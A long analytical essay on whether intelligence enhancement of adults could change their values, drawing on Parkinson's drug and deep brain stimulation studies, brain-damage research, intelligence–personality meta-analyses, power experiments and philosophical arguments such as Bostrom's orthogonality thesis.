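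A brain-to-brain link would join two people instead. It might need only thousands of connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it will probably be feasible soon, though he is not sure it would make anyone much better at hard philosophical problems. Because each partner's feelings could influence the other's, the panel would have to vet both partners and also the linked pair, which has no track record.

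Transplantation would add more than a hundred million neurons, which laboratories would first have to grow. The human brain has about 86 billion, so this is an increase of about 0.1 per cent, but the new cells would have to form useful connections with the existing ones. Doctors have tried similar operations on a smaller scale to treat brain damage, and clusters of human brain cells have integrated into the brains of mice. In 2024 nobody knew how to grow neurons of high enough quality. Even if the new cells did connect, they might do so to circuits that nobody had intended to change, and surgeons could not easily remove them.

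Benson-Tilsen also mentions the more speculative idea of treating adults with signalling molecules that switch on whole programmes of brain development, such as those that help children learn. He says he hasn't looked into it enough to know whether it makes sense. A panel should be wary of it regardless. Children learn whom to trust and care about as well as how to speak, and a treatment that reopened one kind of learning might reopen the other.

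### Running the mind on a computer

In brain emulation, scientists would scan a brain, simulate it in software, and then improve the software. Nobody has done this for a human. Benson-Tilsen wrote in 2024 that researchers had some understanding of what happens inside a neuron in less than a second, but knew little about the processes that take longer than five seconds, which thinking also depends on.

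He rates emulation worst for value drift because the parts of the brain that matter most for values are also among the hardest to copy. The structures beneath the cortex, which are heavily involved in wanting and feeling, are more varied than the cortex, so modelling them accurately would take much more research. Where that research was incomplete, engineers would fill the gaps by trial and error. They could tell within minutes whether an emulation can do algebra, but they might need months to find out whether it still cares about the same people. Trial and error would therefore tend to produce a mind that reasons like the original person but wants different things.

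The table comparing the methods in his 2024 essay has a column for value drift. He warns that he made the numbers up, so the column only shows how he ranks the dangers, and a panel should not use it to estimate them.

One reader objected that keeping a mind's preferences the same while its intelligence grows is the hard part of AI alignment, and that it stays hard when the mind is human. Benson-Tilsen agreed that values are at stake, but listed several advantages of starting with a person:

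- She has had a childhood, and she has a human body and the inborn equipment for empathy.
- Her skull limits the size of her brain, and with one pair of hands she can't do much without other people.
- She can adopt new habits of thought, but can't redesign her own neurons by thinking about them.
- Scientists can add connections or gene variants a few at a time, whereas nobody knows how to make an AI a little more creative without risking a runaway increase.
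- They can see how enhanced people turn out and, with genetic methods, learn which variants go with callousness.

Only an enhanced person's childhood, body and empathy give any reason to expect her values to be good. The limits on her brain and hands reduce the harm she could do if her values were bad, and the last two points help other people notice bad values in time. Learning from how enhanced people turn out also does little to help the panel that approves the first one, because it has no earlier cases to study. Still, emulation differs from the other methods because an emulation loses nearly all of these advantages.

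The argument also depends on the change being fairly small. Another reader, who had researched the field, described experiments in which scientists made the brain cells of unborn mice divide more often. The mice grew bigger but disordered brains and became unusually aggressive and antisocial. Benson-Tilsen replied that humans 15 SD above the mean might go wrong in a similar way, whereas 7 SD is only slightly beyond people who already exist. The reader gave no reference for the experiments, and a mouse with a disordered brain is a poor model for careful changes to a human one. But the experiments at least suggest that extra neurons can reduce sociability.

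### What dopamine drugs have done

All of this is prediction. The panel has to look at patients for evidence of what happens when doctors alter a working adult brain. The best documented example comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys cells that produce dopamine and makes movement slow and stiff. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine.

A psychiatric review, *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (2019), describes Ms. A, a conscientious woman with no history of significant gambling. Four to six months after she started taking the dopamine agonist pramipexole, her occasional trips to the casino became longer and more frequent. She asked her neurologist whether the drug could change someone's personality or cause compulsive behaviour, and the neurologist said it could not. Over the next two years her dose rose from 0.25 to 1 milligram three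 times a day, and she gambled away a million dollars, some of it from the family business. She knew her gambling was harmful, but she couldn't stop. After she gave up the drug, the urge disappeared within 10 to 14 days. The business had to close, and years later her family relationships were still strained.

Ms. A still condemned what she was doing and would have given an examiner the same answers about her values as before, so she had not undergone value drift in the strict sense. The drug seems to have created a desire so strong that she acted against those values. For the people who depended on her, this was hardly better than a change of values. A panel therefore has to examine an enhanced person's behavior as well as her stated values.

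Cases like hers are fairly common. In the DOMINION study, which Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010, researchers interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and found compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour or eating in 13.6 per cent of them. The rate was 17.1 per cent among patients taking an agonist and 6.9 per cent among the others. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that a manufacturer supported the study and that the researchers chose patients at random during scheduled clinic visits. But they did not assign the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

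Other evidence makes it unlikely that the disease alone is responsible. Two studies in the 2019 review compared patients who had not yet taken any medication with healthy people and found no difference in impulse-control symptoms. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, reports rates of 12.7 per cent among 613 patients and 1.6 per cent among 179 people without the disease, and the risk rose with the agonist dose. Jean-Christophe Corvol and his colleagues followed 411 patients, many of them on agonists, and found that about 45 per cent developed an impulse-control disorder within five years. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that these disorders also became more common with higher doses and longer use, and gradually resolved after patients stopped the drugs. DOMINION, however, found no link with dose.

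The delay should worry a panel that plans to enhance someone in steps. In one study the review describes, 39 per cent of patients who started an agonist without any such disorder developed one within four years, and half of those cases began more than 23 months after the first dose. An examiner who checked these patients at six months would have cleared most of those who later developed a disorder.

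The likely mechanism is that early Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine unevenly. The upper part of the striatum, which handles movement, loses more than the lower part, which handles reward, so a dose that is right for the upper part may be too much for the lower. Before treatment, patients learn normally from punishment but poorly from reward. A dopamine agonist reverses this, and someone who learns much more from winning than from losing will find it hard to stop gambling.

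None of the main enhancement methods relies on these drugs, so the percentages don't apply to healthy enhanced adults. Even among patients, *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) found rates between 2.6 and 34.8 per cent in the Parkinson's studies it reviewed. The mechanism is more relevant, because a treatment meant to improve thinking could also alter motivation unintentionally. Doctors prescribed these drugs to improve movement and altered motivation as well, since both depend on dopamine. Screening would remove some of the risk, since people who have a history of addiction or who seek novelty are more vulnerable. It might not have excluded Ms. A, who had long-standing depression and anxiety but no gambling problem.

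### What electrodes in the brain have done

Deep brain stimulation is the existing treatment most similar to the proposed implants. Surgeons place electrodes in a small brain structure that helps control movement, usually the subthalamic nucleus, and a steady current relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Since the 2000s, patients, relatives and ethicists have reported that some people are different after treatment.

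In *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2021) answered critics of their view that ethicists had overstated the effect of deep brain stimulation on personality. They argue that only established, replicable and valid data can settle whether stimulation changes personality, and that people who make unsupported claims bear responsibility if those claims frighten patients into refusing a useful treatment. Much of the early evidence was weak because it came from case reports, or from interviews in which people tried to remember what a patient had been like months or years before.

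Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, avoided this problem by starting before the operation. They asked patients which three of their own characteristics they most feared losing. The patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, then rated how strongly the patient showed each one before surgery and again six and twelve months afterwards. Average ratings rose among the 49 pairs who completed the study. At six months, 27 patients had changed by at least 1 SD on at least one characteristic. There were 38 rises of that size, and four patients accounted for the five falls. On caring, kindness and generosity, five patients reported a rise of that size and none reported a fall, while care partners reported a rise in five patients and a fall in one.

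This is the most encouraging evidence a panel could find about electrodes, but it comes from sick people who were getting better treatment. Some of the improvement may be relief, although it did not correlate with the improvement in movement, and the study had no comparison group without surgery. It also covered only the traits each patient had named, most often cheerfulness and sociability. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* addresses values more directly and reports that stimulation did not significantly alter which activities patients preferred. That measure is narrow, because someone can still prefer gardening after she stops caring about her neighbours.

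Other studies have found a shift towards impulsiveness. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham and colleagues (2015) gave personality questionnaires to 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Patients scored lower on persistence and on "self-transcendence", where a low score suggests a more self-centred person. Relatives reported that the patients thought less about consequences before acting. *Becoming more oneself?* reports that the patients rated themselves as unchanged on that point. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* studied 32 patients, 17 with stimulation and 15 with drug pumps. Both patients and relatives described less conscientiousness and more neuroticism.

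In before-and-after studies, it is hard to separate the effects of the current from those of other changes after surgery, such as changes in medication and the progress of the disease. Comparing the same patients with the device on and off avoids most of this problem. *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* (2026) describes 19 patients who were tested in both conditions on a simple task, pressing a button for one signal and holding back for another. With the current on, they reacted faster but also pressed more often when they should have held back. Both effects involved the same pathway between the subthalamic nucleus and a region of the cortex that helps control movement, so a surgeon may be unable to speed up reactions without also causing some of these errors.

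For a healthy adult with implants, the studies suggest that a few electrodes can stay in the brain for a year without making most people less kind. They are much less reassuring about a million electrodes spread across many regions. Deep brain stimulation also aims to bring patients back towards their old selves, and the patients in Merner's study did move in that direction, but an enhanced person has no such earlier state to return to. Pham's results suggest asking relatives, as well as the person herself, about any changes.

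### High intelligence with little compassion

The evidence closest to harmful drift comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients who had acquired such damage as adults, from burst blood vessels or surgery to remove tumours. A psychologist who didn't know the purpose of the study rated their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt from interviews and family reports. Five of the six had the most severe impairment on all three. The patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143, and the one who scored 143, a level that about one person in 500 reaches, was among the five.

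The researchers gave these patients 50 short scenarios and compared their answers with those of 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The groups did not differ on ordinary practical choices, or on moral choices that involved harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. They did differ on choices that involved doing the harm directly, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

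Even then, the patients were not indifferent to right and wrong. Eight of the 21 direct-harm scenarios were easy, such as abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it, and every patient refused. The other 13 set a terrible act against a greater good, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. The patients' odds of agreeing to these acts were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible, but lacked the emotion that makes most people hold back when those rules conflict.

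Although the patients' answers look like harmful drift, nobody had tested these six people before their injuries, and approving of pushing someone off a bridge in a story is very different from doing it. Some kind and thoughtful people would give the same answers after long reflection. However, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, describes the same result in other work and adds that such patients tend to judge an act by its outcome and overlook what the person intended.

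Damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), patients with this damage approved of sacrificing one person to save others significantly less often than healthy people did, and they showed stronger bodily signs of emotion. A physical change to the brain can therefore shift moral judgement in either direction, depending on the region affected.

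Healthy adults who were enhanced would not suffer the injury these patients did, because nobody proposes to remove part of their frontal lobes. Implants would come closest to that injury, because they would put very large numbers of electrodes into the brain, and today's electrodes kill the neurons around them. A panel that chose implants would have good reason to keep them out of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and its main connections. An intelligence test can't detect this kind of loss. The patient with an IQ of 143 would have passed one easily, and could probably have explained why it is wrong to kill.

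## Whether higher intelligence itself changes how people treat others

Even if surgeons left every brain circuit for compassion and guilt untouched, thinking better might change what the candidate cares about. She might stop accepting her excuses for neglecting strangers, or her reasons for helping them. Philosophers have mostly argued about this in connection with machines. Psychologists have a great deal of data on how intelligence correlates with kindness in ordinary people, but none on anyone whose intelligence rose by several standard deviations.

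### Any goal with any intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. For example, a highly intelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

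Bostrom argues that even very high intelligence need not lead someone to discover what is right and want to do it, though full rationality might. He borrows Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, someone could plan very well while lacking whatever faculty motivates people to act on moral facts. The brain-damaged patient with an IQ of 143 and severely impaired guilt is close to a real example.

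The thesis means that the panel can't assume greater intelligence will make a candidate good, but it also gives no reason to expect her to become bad. It concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom adds that a possible combination of intelligence and goals may be hard to build. He also thinks human minds occupy a tiny part of the range. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem utterly different, but their brains were nearly identical in design. If intelligence and goals are independent, a procedure that added only intelligence would leave the candidate's goals unchanged, but no known procedure adds only intelligence. Bostrom says that an enhanced brain emulation might keep the original person's motives, but that copying or enhancement could easily corrupt them.

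His second argument is more encouraging. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to keep them from changing. He calls this goal-content integrity. A candidate who wants strangers to do well should want her later self to share that goal, as Parfit's young Russian did when he signed away his estates.

Bostrom admits that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Some people knowingly choose to change their values. For example, a man who isn't fond of children may decide to become a father because he expects to love the child for its own sake once it arrives. People may also revise some of their goals to reduce conflicts between them, and an enhanced person would probably notice more of these conflicts than she used to.

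Several of Bostrom's exceptions could help the panel. An agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to be moved by compassion. It may also make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody will bargain with it otherwise. A candidate who badly wanted to remain compassionate and needed the panel's trust would have both reasons to resist drift.

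But goal-content integrity protects whatever goals an agent currently has. If the candidate's values changed for the worse before anyone noticed, she would then have a reason to protect the new ones, even as the panel tried to restore the old ones.

### Could clear thinking lead to ethics?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues from premises Bostrom accepts that a superintelligent machine would tend to become ethical. He starts with a machine told to produce as many paperclips as possible. This instruction is too vague to follow because it doesn't specify, for example, whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold paper. Programmers can't settle every such question beforehand, so the machine has to work out for itself what its goal means.

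This creates a puzzle that Petersen traces to the philosopher David Hume. To learn a final goal, the machine needs a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, but any such standard looks like the real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, meaning the fit among everything the machine believes and wants. Coherence can guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal. He thinks people reason this way too. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think he has improved, not just swapped one arbitrary goal for another.

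Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Her character Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, which Hortense fails to do.

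Petersen then applies this to software, which can copy itself. A machine planning for its future would find no sharp line between a later version of itself and a separate descendant. It would also find none between its earlier versions and the people who designed it, so the designers' intentions would bear on what its goal is. Nor is there a sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's. The machine would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is. He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. His argument does not cover a machine with a goal simple enough to specify completely.

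The early steps of Petersen's argument apply fairly well to a human candidate. Someone who wants to "help people" also has to work out what that involves, and greater intelligence should help her do it. But the later steps apply poorly because she has one body and can't copy herself, and Petersen concedes that the boundaries between human beings are hard to dissolve when each seems to be a distinct organism. His argument would apply better to a brain emulation, though other dangers are greater for an emulation than for an enhanced human.

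Coherence also doesn't guarantee kindness. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. Most people have both kind and selfish motives, and can reduce the conflict between them by giving up either. A candidate who starts out unusually kind has more reason to give up the selfish ones, so Petersen's argument supports careful selection more than it supports trusting intelligence alone.

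Even if Petersen is right, someone who weighed everyone's goals impartially could conclude that a few people should die for the sake of many. Petersen might call her superethical, but she would count as a failure under the panel's list as soon as she began preparing to act on that conclusion.

### Steering one's own values

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* relies on self-knowledge instead, claiming that "value stability scales with introspection". Most people never try to steer their values, and most of those who try know little about how the brain produces motives.

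The essay includes cases that show how little control self-knowledge gives people today, because they can see a problem without being able to reach the mechanism behind it. People with clinical depression often say that they want to enjoy what they used to enjoy, but they don't know how. A woman with a brain electrode that produced erotic pleasure pressed the button so much that she neglected all her obligations. Ms. A's Parkinson's drug turned her into a gambler, even though she understood that her behaviour was harmful.

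One argument is that states like these matter less for safety because people crippled by them can't do much harm. Changes that leave a person fully effective are more worrying, such as losing empathy for people outside her own group. This loss might also be harder to notice from within. A depressed person suffers and knows that something is wrong, whereas someone who has stopped caring about outsiders may simply think about them less. To correct this, she would have to be checking for the change and want to reverse it. Introspection could just as easily help a person get rid of guilt she found inconvenient.

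Some evidence suggests that more intelligent people are more introspective. In *Appendix G* to their 2023 book on personality and ability, the psychologists Stanek and Ones report a weak correlation of 0.14 between general mental ability and introspection, based on 61 samples with 29,774 people. However, people who introspect more do not necessarily understand themselves more accurately.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen raises the worry that people would become "more capable but not wiser". He compares this to a small child with an adult's strength. Such a child would do little damage if it also had an adult's self-control. He argues that competent but unwise people can already endanger everyone with new technology, so adding competence alone would make this danger worse. He includes this in a list of reasons he has tried to take seriously, but warns that many of them, as stated,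 do not match his own beliefs.

The comparison holds up for self-control, at least. Stanek and Ones report a correlation of 0.01 between general ability and self-control, from 36,714 people, so knowing that someone is brilliant barely helps predict their self-control. Wisdom is harder to test because psychologists have no agreed measure of it. One reader of the essay argued that good strategic judgement must have little to do with intelligence, because about 11 million people should have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. Other estimates in the discussion put the number of people with IQs that high between one million and 7.5 million. Either way, he assumes that anyone with good judgement would agree with him about AI, and many of these people may have thought about it and disagreed.

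### What the data show about intelligence and kindness

Of the five broad traits psychologists usually use to describe personality, agreeableness is the closest to concern for humanity. It covers compassion, trust, modesty and getting along with others. It is an imperfect substitute because most questionnaires measure how people see themselves, and because a person can be warm to everyone she meets without caring much about people she will never meet.

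The meta-analysis *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) pooled the results of 272 studies covering 162,636 people. The average correlation between agreeableness and general intelligence, based on 109,984 of those people, was 0.00. In a sample this large, that rules out any sizeable straight-line relationship across the ordinary range of intelligence.

Results for narrower traits are less consistent. On one widely used questionnaire, altruism had a correlation of −0.07 with intelligence among 28,635 people, so more intelligent people described themselves as very slightly less altruistic. A different questionnaire gave −0.01 among 29,659 people. Compassion had a correlation of 0.10 on one scale and 0.01 on another, in smaller samples of 3,044 and 1,477 people. Even when these scales share a name, they measure somewhat different things. One compassion scale, for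 example, asks whether people would feel sorry for an animal caught in a trap. *Is IQ related to the Big Five personality trait "agreeableness"?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024), which used that scale with 493 people, reports a slight positive link between IQ and some parts of agreeableness.

The quality of the intelligence test may also matter. In the 16 studies that used the Wechsler scale, a long test that an examiner gives in person, Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.12 between intelligence and agreeableness. Those studies included only 3,189 people in total, but they are a reason not to treat a correlation of zero as settled.

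One much larger number seems to contradict all this. In *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), the book to which the appendix belongs, Stanek and Ones report that compassion generally goes with higher ability. They drew on 1,325 studies from more than 50 countries, according to the chapter *Our Methodology*. Across 357,568 people, compassion and general ability had a correlation of 0.21, or 0.26 after correcting for the unreliability of the tests. Stanek and Ones suggest that compassionate people benefit from helping others because it builds goodwill they can draw on later.

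Nearly all those people, about 354,500, came from a single study, Project Talent, in which brighter participants described themselves as more compassionate. In *Appendix H*, Stanek and Ones repeat the analysis without it, and the correlation across the remaining 16 samples, with 3,021 people, is −0.01. Project Talent was large and representative, so its result deserves some weight. But its size doesn't correct a peculiarity in how it measured compassion, and the chapter says, about another trait, that it is hard to know whether Project Talent's results would appear in a wider set of studies. For fluid ability, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, Stanek and Ones found a correlation of −0.05 with compassion among 41,967 people.

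Research on unpleasant traits gives much the same picture. Psychologists group narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy as the "dark triad". Michels's *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (2022) pooled 143 studies and found no meaningful link between intelligence and any of the three. Intelligence did have a small negative correlation with the side of psychopathy most related to antisocial behaviour and crime. There is much less evidence on narcissism and Machiavellianism, with only 15 results each, compared with 192 for psychopathy.

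Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological research and tools online, reports that the correlations in that meta-analysis ranged from −0.06 to 0.08. In its own sample of 701 people, more intelligent participants tended to be less narcissistic (−0.20) and less sadistic (−0.24), but no less Machiavellian (−0.02). One sample of that size is weaker evidence than 143 studies, but it does not support the idea that more intelligent people are more malevolent.

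These averages come mostly from people of ordinary ability, but some studies have looked at gifted people. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* (2022), which compares members of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, with the general population, also reviews earlier work. It reports that only two of the five broad traits, openness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood), have shown reliable links with giftedness, which leaves out agreeableness. Gifted people tend to be more open to experience and less neurotic.

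All this supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the smartest people have much the same prosocial motives as everyone else. It is also what we would expect if intelligence and kindness were nearly independent within the human range. But it also means that very intelligent people are about as likely to be callous as anyone else. If one person in a hundred is seriously callous, then a thousand geniuses will include about ten who are, and those ten will be better at getting what they want. Selecting for intelligence is therefore not enough, and kindness has to be selected for separately.

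Openness, unlike agreeableness, rises with intelligence, and it may matter more for value drift. Anglim and colleagues found that intelligence had a correlation of 0.25 with enjoying ideas and 0.16 with openness to values, which reflects liberal and unconventional views. The more intelligent participants were no less kind on average, but somewhat less attached to conventional opinions. A candidate whose kindness is based on a religious or family tradition might question that tradition after enhancement. Her kindness could survive this, as it does for many people who lose their faith, but the panel should find out what it is based on.

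### Extrapolating to seven standard deviations

Suppose that a trait has a correlation of r with ability, that greater ability causes the difference, and that the effect is a straight line however far one goes. The expected change in the trait is then simple to calculate:

change in trait (in SD) = r × gain in ability (in SD)

With a correlation of 0.05, a gain of 7 SD raises the trait by 0.35 SD. This would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. With a correlation of −0.05, she would fall to about the 36th. Many studies could not tell these two correlations apart. The published estimates give these results:

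| Trait | Source | Correlation | Change after a gain of 50 IQ points | Change after a gain of 7 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anglim and colleagues | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Altruism, on the questionnaire with the lower result | Anglim and colleagues | −0.07 | −0.23 SD | −0.49 SD |
| Compassion, with Project Talent | Stanek and Ones | 0.21 | +0.70 SD | +1.47 SD |
| Compassion, without Project Talent | Stanek and Ones | −0.01 | −0.03 SD | −0.07 SD |
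| Openness to values | Anglim and colleagues | 0.16 | +0.53 SD | +1.12 SD |

Depending on whether one study is included, an enhanced person would be either far more compassionate than average or hardly changed. But even the worst figure in the table would not turn a kind person into a cruel one. A candidate who starts 1.5 SD above the mean for altruism is more altruistic than about 93 per cent of people. If she lost 0.49 SD, she would still be more altruistic than about 84 per cent.

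That would be reassuring if the assumptions were sound, but the assumption of a straight line is doubtful because almost nobody in the data has an IQ near the target. If the 109,984 people in the agreeableness analysis were typical of the population, about 150 of them would have an IQ above 145, three or four would be above 160, and probably none would be above 175. For a candidate who went from 145 to 195, most of the increase would be in a range where nobody has any data.

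A correlation can also miss a collapse in kindness at the top of the intelligence scale. If kindness didn't depend on intelligence up to an IQ of 145, but fell by one standard deviation (SD) for every 15 points above that, the correlation in the whole population would be roughly −0.001, because only about one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. That would round to zero in any published table. Yet someone 7 SD above the mean in intelligence would have lost 4 SD of kindness, enough to put a person of average kindness below all but about one in 30,000 people. Nobody has evidence that such a collapse happens, but data on ordinary people can't exclude it, or a sharp rise in kindness either.

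It is also unsafe to assume that intelligence causes the personality traits that correlate with it. It may well do so, and *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (2024) calls this "the intelligence-as-cause perspective". For example, people who learn easily may come to enjoy ideas, and people who solve problems well may have less to worry about. But a third factor can also produce a correlation. Anglim and colleagues point out that some illnesses both impair thinking and make people more neurotic, which might explain why the link between low intelligence and neuroticism is much stronger in samples of people over 60. If illness is responsible, making a healthy person more intelligent would not make her calmer. A correlation of zero might also hide two real effects that cancel out. Intelligence might, for instance, make people better at understanding others' needs but less in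 need of others' help. An enhancement could strengthen one of these effects without the other.

Besides, these studies compare different people, whereas the panel wants to know what happens when one person changes. The two comparisons can give opposite results. Good typists are both faster and more accurate than bad ones, so speed goes with accuracy across an office, but any one typist who speeds up will make more mistakes.

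Something similar may be true of intelligence and kindness, judging by how both change with age. In the data that Anglim and colleagues collected, fluid ability rises until people are in their mid-twenties and then declines, while agreeableness increases with age. Older adults are therefore kinder on average than younger ones, even though they reason more slowly about new problems. This doesn't show that losing fluid ability makes people kinder, since older adults have also had decades of experience, work and family life. But it does show that traits can change a good deal over adult life without intelligence driving the change. A candidate who spends ten years being enhanced will also be ten years older, and the panel would struggle to tell whether enhancement or age had changed her.

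Researchers can't easily settle this by raising people's intelligence. As Anglim and colleagues note, the gains from brain training rarely last or carry over to other tasks, and a real increase seems to require large changes in how people live, especially in childhood. An adult who gained 50 IQ points would also differ from someone who had always had them, because she would have to learn in middle age how to live among slower people, which the other person had a whole childhood to learn. Her new position might also change her, apart from any effect of her intelligence.

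Finally, every figure in the table is an average, but the panel is deciding about individuals. Enhancement could leave average kindness unchanged while making some people kinder and others less kind. If the changes followed a normal curve with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.5, only about one in 740 candidates who started 1.5 SD above the mean in kindness would end up less kind than the average person. If the SD of the changes were 1, about one in 15 would. Which figure is closer to the truth can't be determined from correlations between intelligence and personality. To find out, someone would have to measure the same people before and after enhancement.

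## What power and distance from ordinary people could do

Enhancement would change a candidate's position in society as well as her brain. Governments and scientists would probably come to rely on her, which would give her more power than she had before. She might know nobody who could follow her work, and she would face decisions that no human has had to make. Any of this could change what she cares about, even if the procedure left her motives untouched.

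Power is the easiest of these changes to study, because experimenters can assign it at random. Their results are much less clear than the saying "power corrupts" suggests.

### Remembering power

Psychologists often study power without giving participants any real power. They ask some people to write about a time when they had power over somebody and others about a time when somebody had power over them, then compare the two groups. Adam Galinsky and colleagues did this with 42 students in 2006. The students then read a story in which they and a colleague have a bad evening at a restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague emails the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The student knows this is sarcasm, but the friend can't tell.

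The students rated how sincere the friend would think the message was. Those who had written about having power gave an average rating of 3.74, compared with 4.84 for the others. This difference of 0.77 SD is large for this kind of study. The students who had written about having power seemed more likely to forget that the friend didn't know what they knew.

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the experiment with 2,969 people at 20 universities and online, after taking advice from Galinsky on the design. The averages were 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 SD, and the margin of error ruled out a difference much above 0.10 SD. The effect was no larger among people who wrote more about their experience of power. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated another experiment from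 the same paper, which tested whether people drawing a letter E on their own foreheads made it readable to someone facing them. Results from an American online sample tended in the direction Galinsky had found, but those from the British and in-person samples did not. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect, with a plausible range from 0.55 to 1.33.

Lammers and colleagues offer one defence of the method. They found that its effect depends on how easily people can recall an experience of power. If some groups find this harder than others, that could explain some of the failures. This dependence on recall would also make the method a poor guide to enhancement, since a candidate with real power would not need to recall any.

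Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi used the same writing task in *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (2014), but measured the brain's response. When you watch somebody squeeze a ball, the brain areas you would use to squeeze one yourself become slightly more active, which is called motor resonance. The researchers showed people a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball, sent magnetic pulses into the brain area that controls the hand, and recorded how strongly a muscle responded. The study had 45 participants in three groups, according to *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014), an article in the student newspaper The Varsity. Participants who had written about having power showed less resonance, and those who had written about lacking it showed more.

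Farwaha and Obhi (2019) later reported a similar pattern in *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram*. The 27 students they analysed had first compared how many Instagram followers they had with how many accounts they followed. While watching the hand, students with fewer followers than accounts they followed showed a 14 per cent stronger muscle response on average, and students with more followers showed a 26 per cent weaker one. Followers were not assigned at random, though, so popular students may have differed in other ways.

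Farmer, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements*, looked for a related effect in behaviour. People tend to copy a finger movement they are watching, even when it slows them down. In five experiments, one of which used the writing task, neither power nor status changed this tendency, and the data favoured no effect over some effect every time. The study used a different measure from Hogeveen's experiment, so it was not a direct repeat, but it is a reason for doubt. Farwaha and Obhi also concede that little direct evidence links motor resonance to empathy.

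Other findings on power and empathy are mixed. *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, which Luo and Schnall presented at a 2023 conference, reports five studies in which powerful participants showed less empathy, by an amount that varied with their personalities. But the review *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* describes research in which powerful people were especially good at recognising facial expressions. These findings could both be true, since a person can recognise what someone feels without caring about it.

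### Leaders with money to share out

A stronger kind of experiment gives people control over real money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues let leaders decide what they and their followers would earn. Leaders could choose an option that was good for the group, or one that raised their own earnings but left less for the group as a whole. In the first study, with 478 participants, having more followers made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense, and so did having more freedom to choose.

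The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Corruption was highest among those who had both a lot of power and high testosterone to begin with. Honest people made fewer selfish decisions at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. If, for example, honest leaders at first took the selfish option 10 per cent of the time and other leaders 30 per cent, and power then added 20 percentage points to both, the honest leaders would still be the better group but would cheat their followers three times as often as before. A panel that had picked them for their honesty would have chosen the better group without expecting this increase.

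Giurge, Van Dijke and colleagues also separated the two kinds of power in a related experiment, *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019). Leaders with more followers used less principled moral reasoning, while leaders with more freedom to enforce their will acted more selfishly. Giurge and colleagues conclude that power encourages self-interest even outside the setting where a person holds it.

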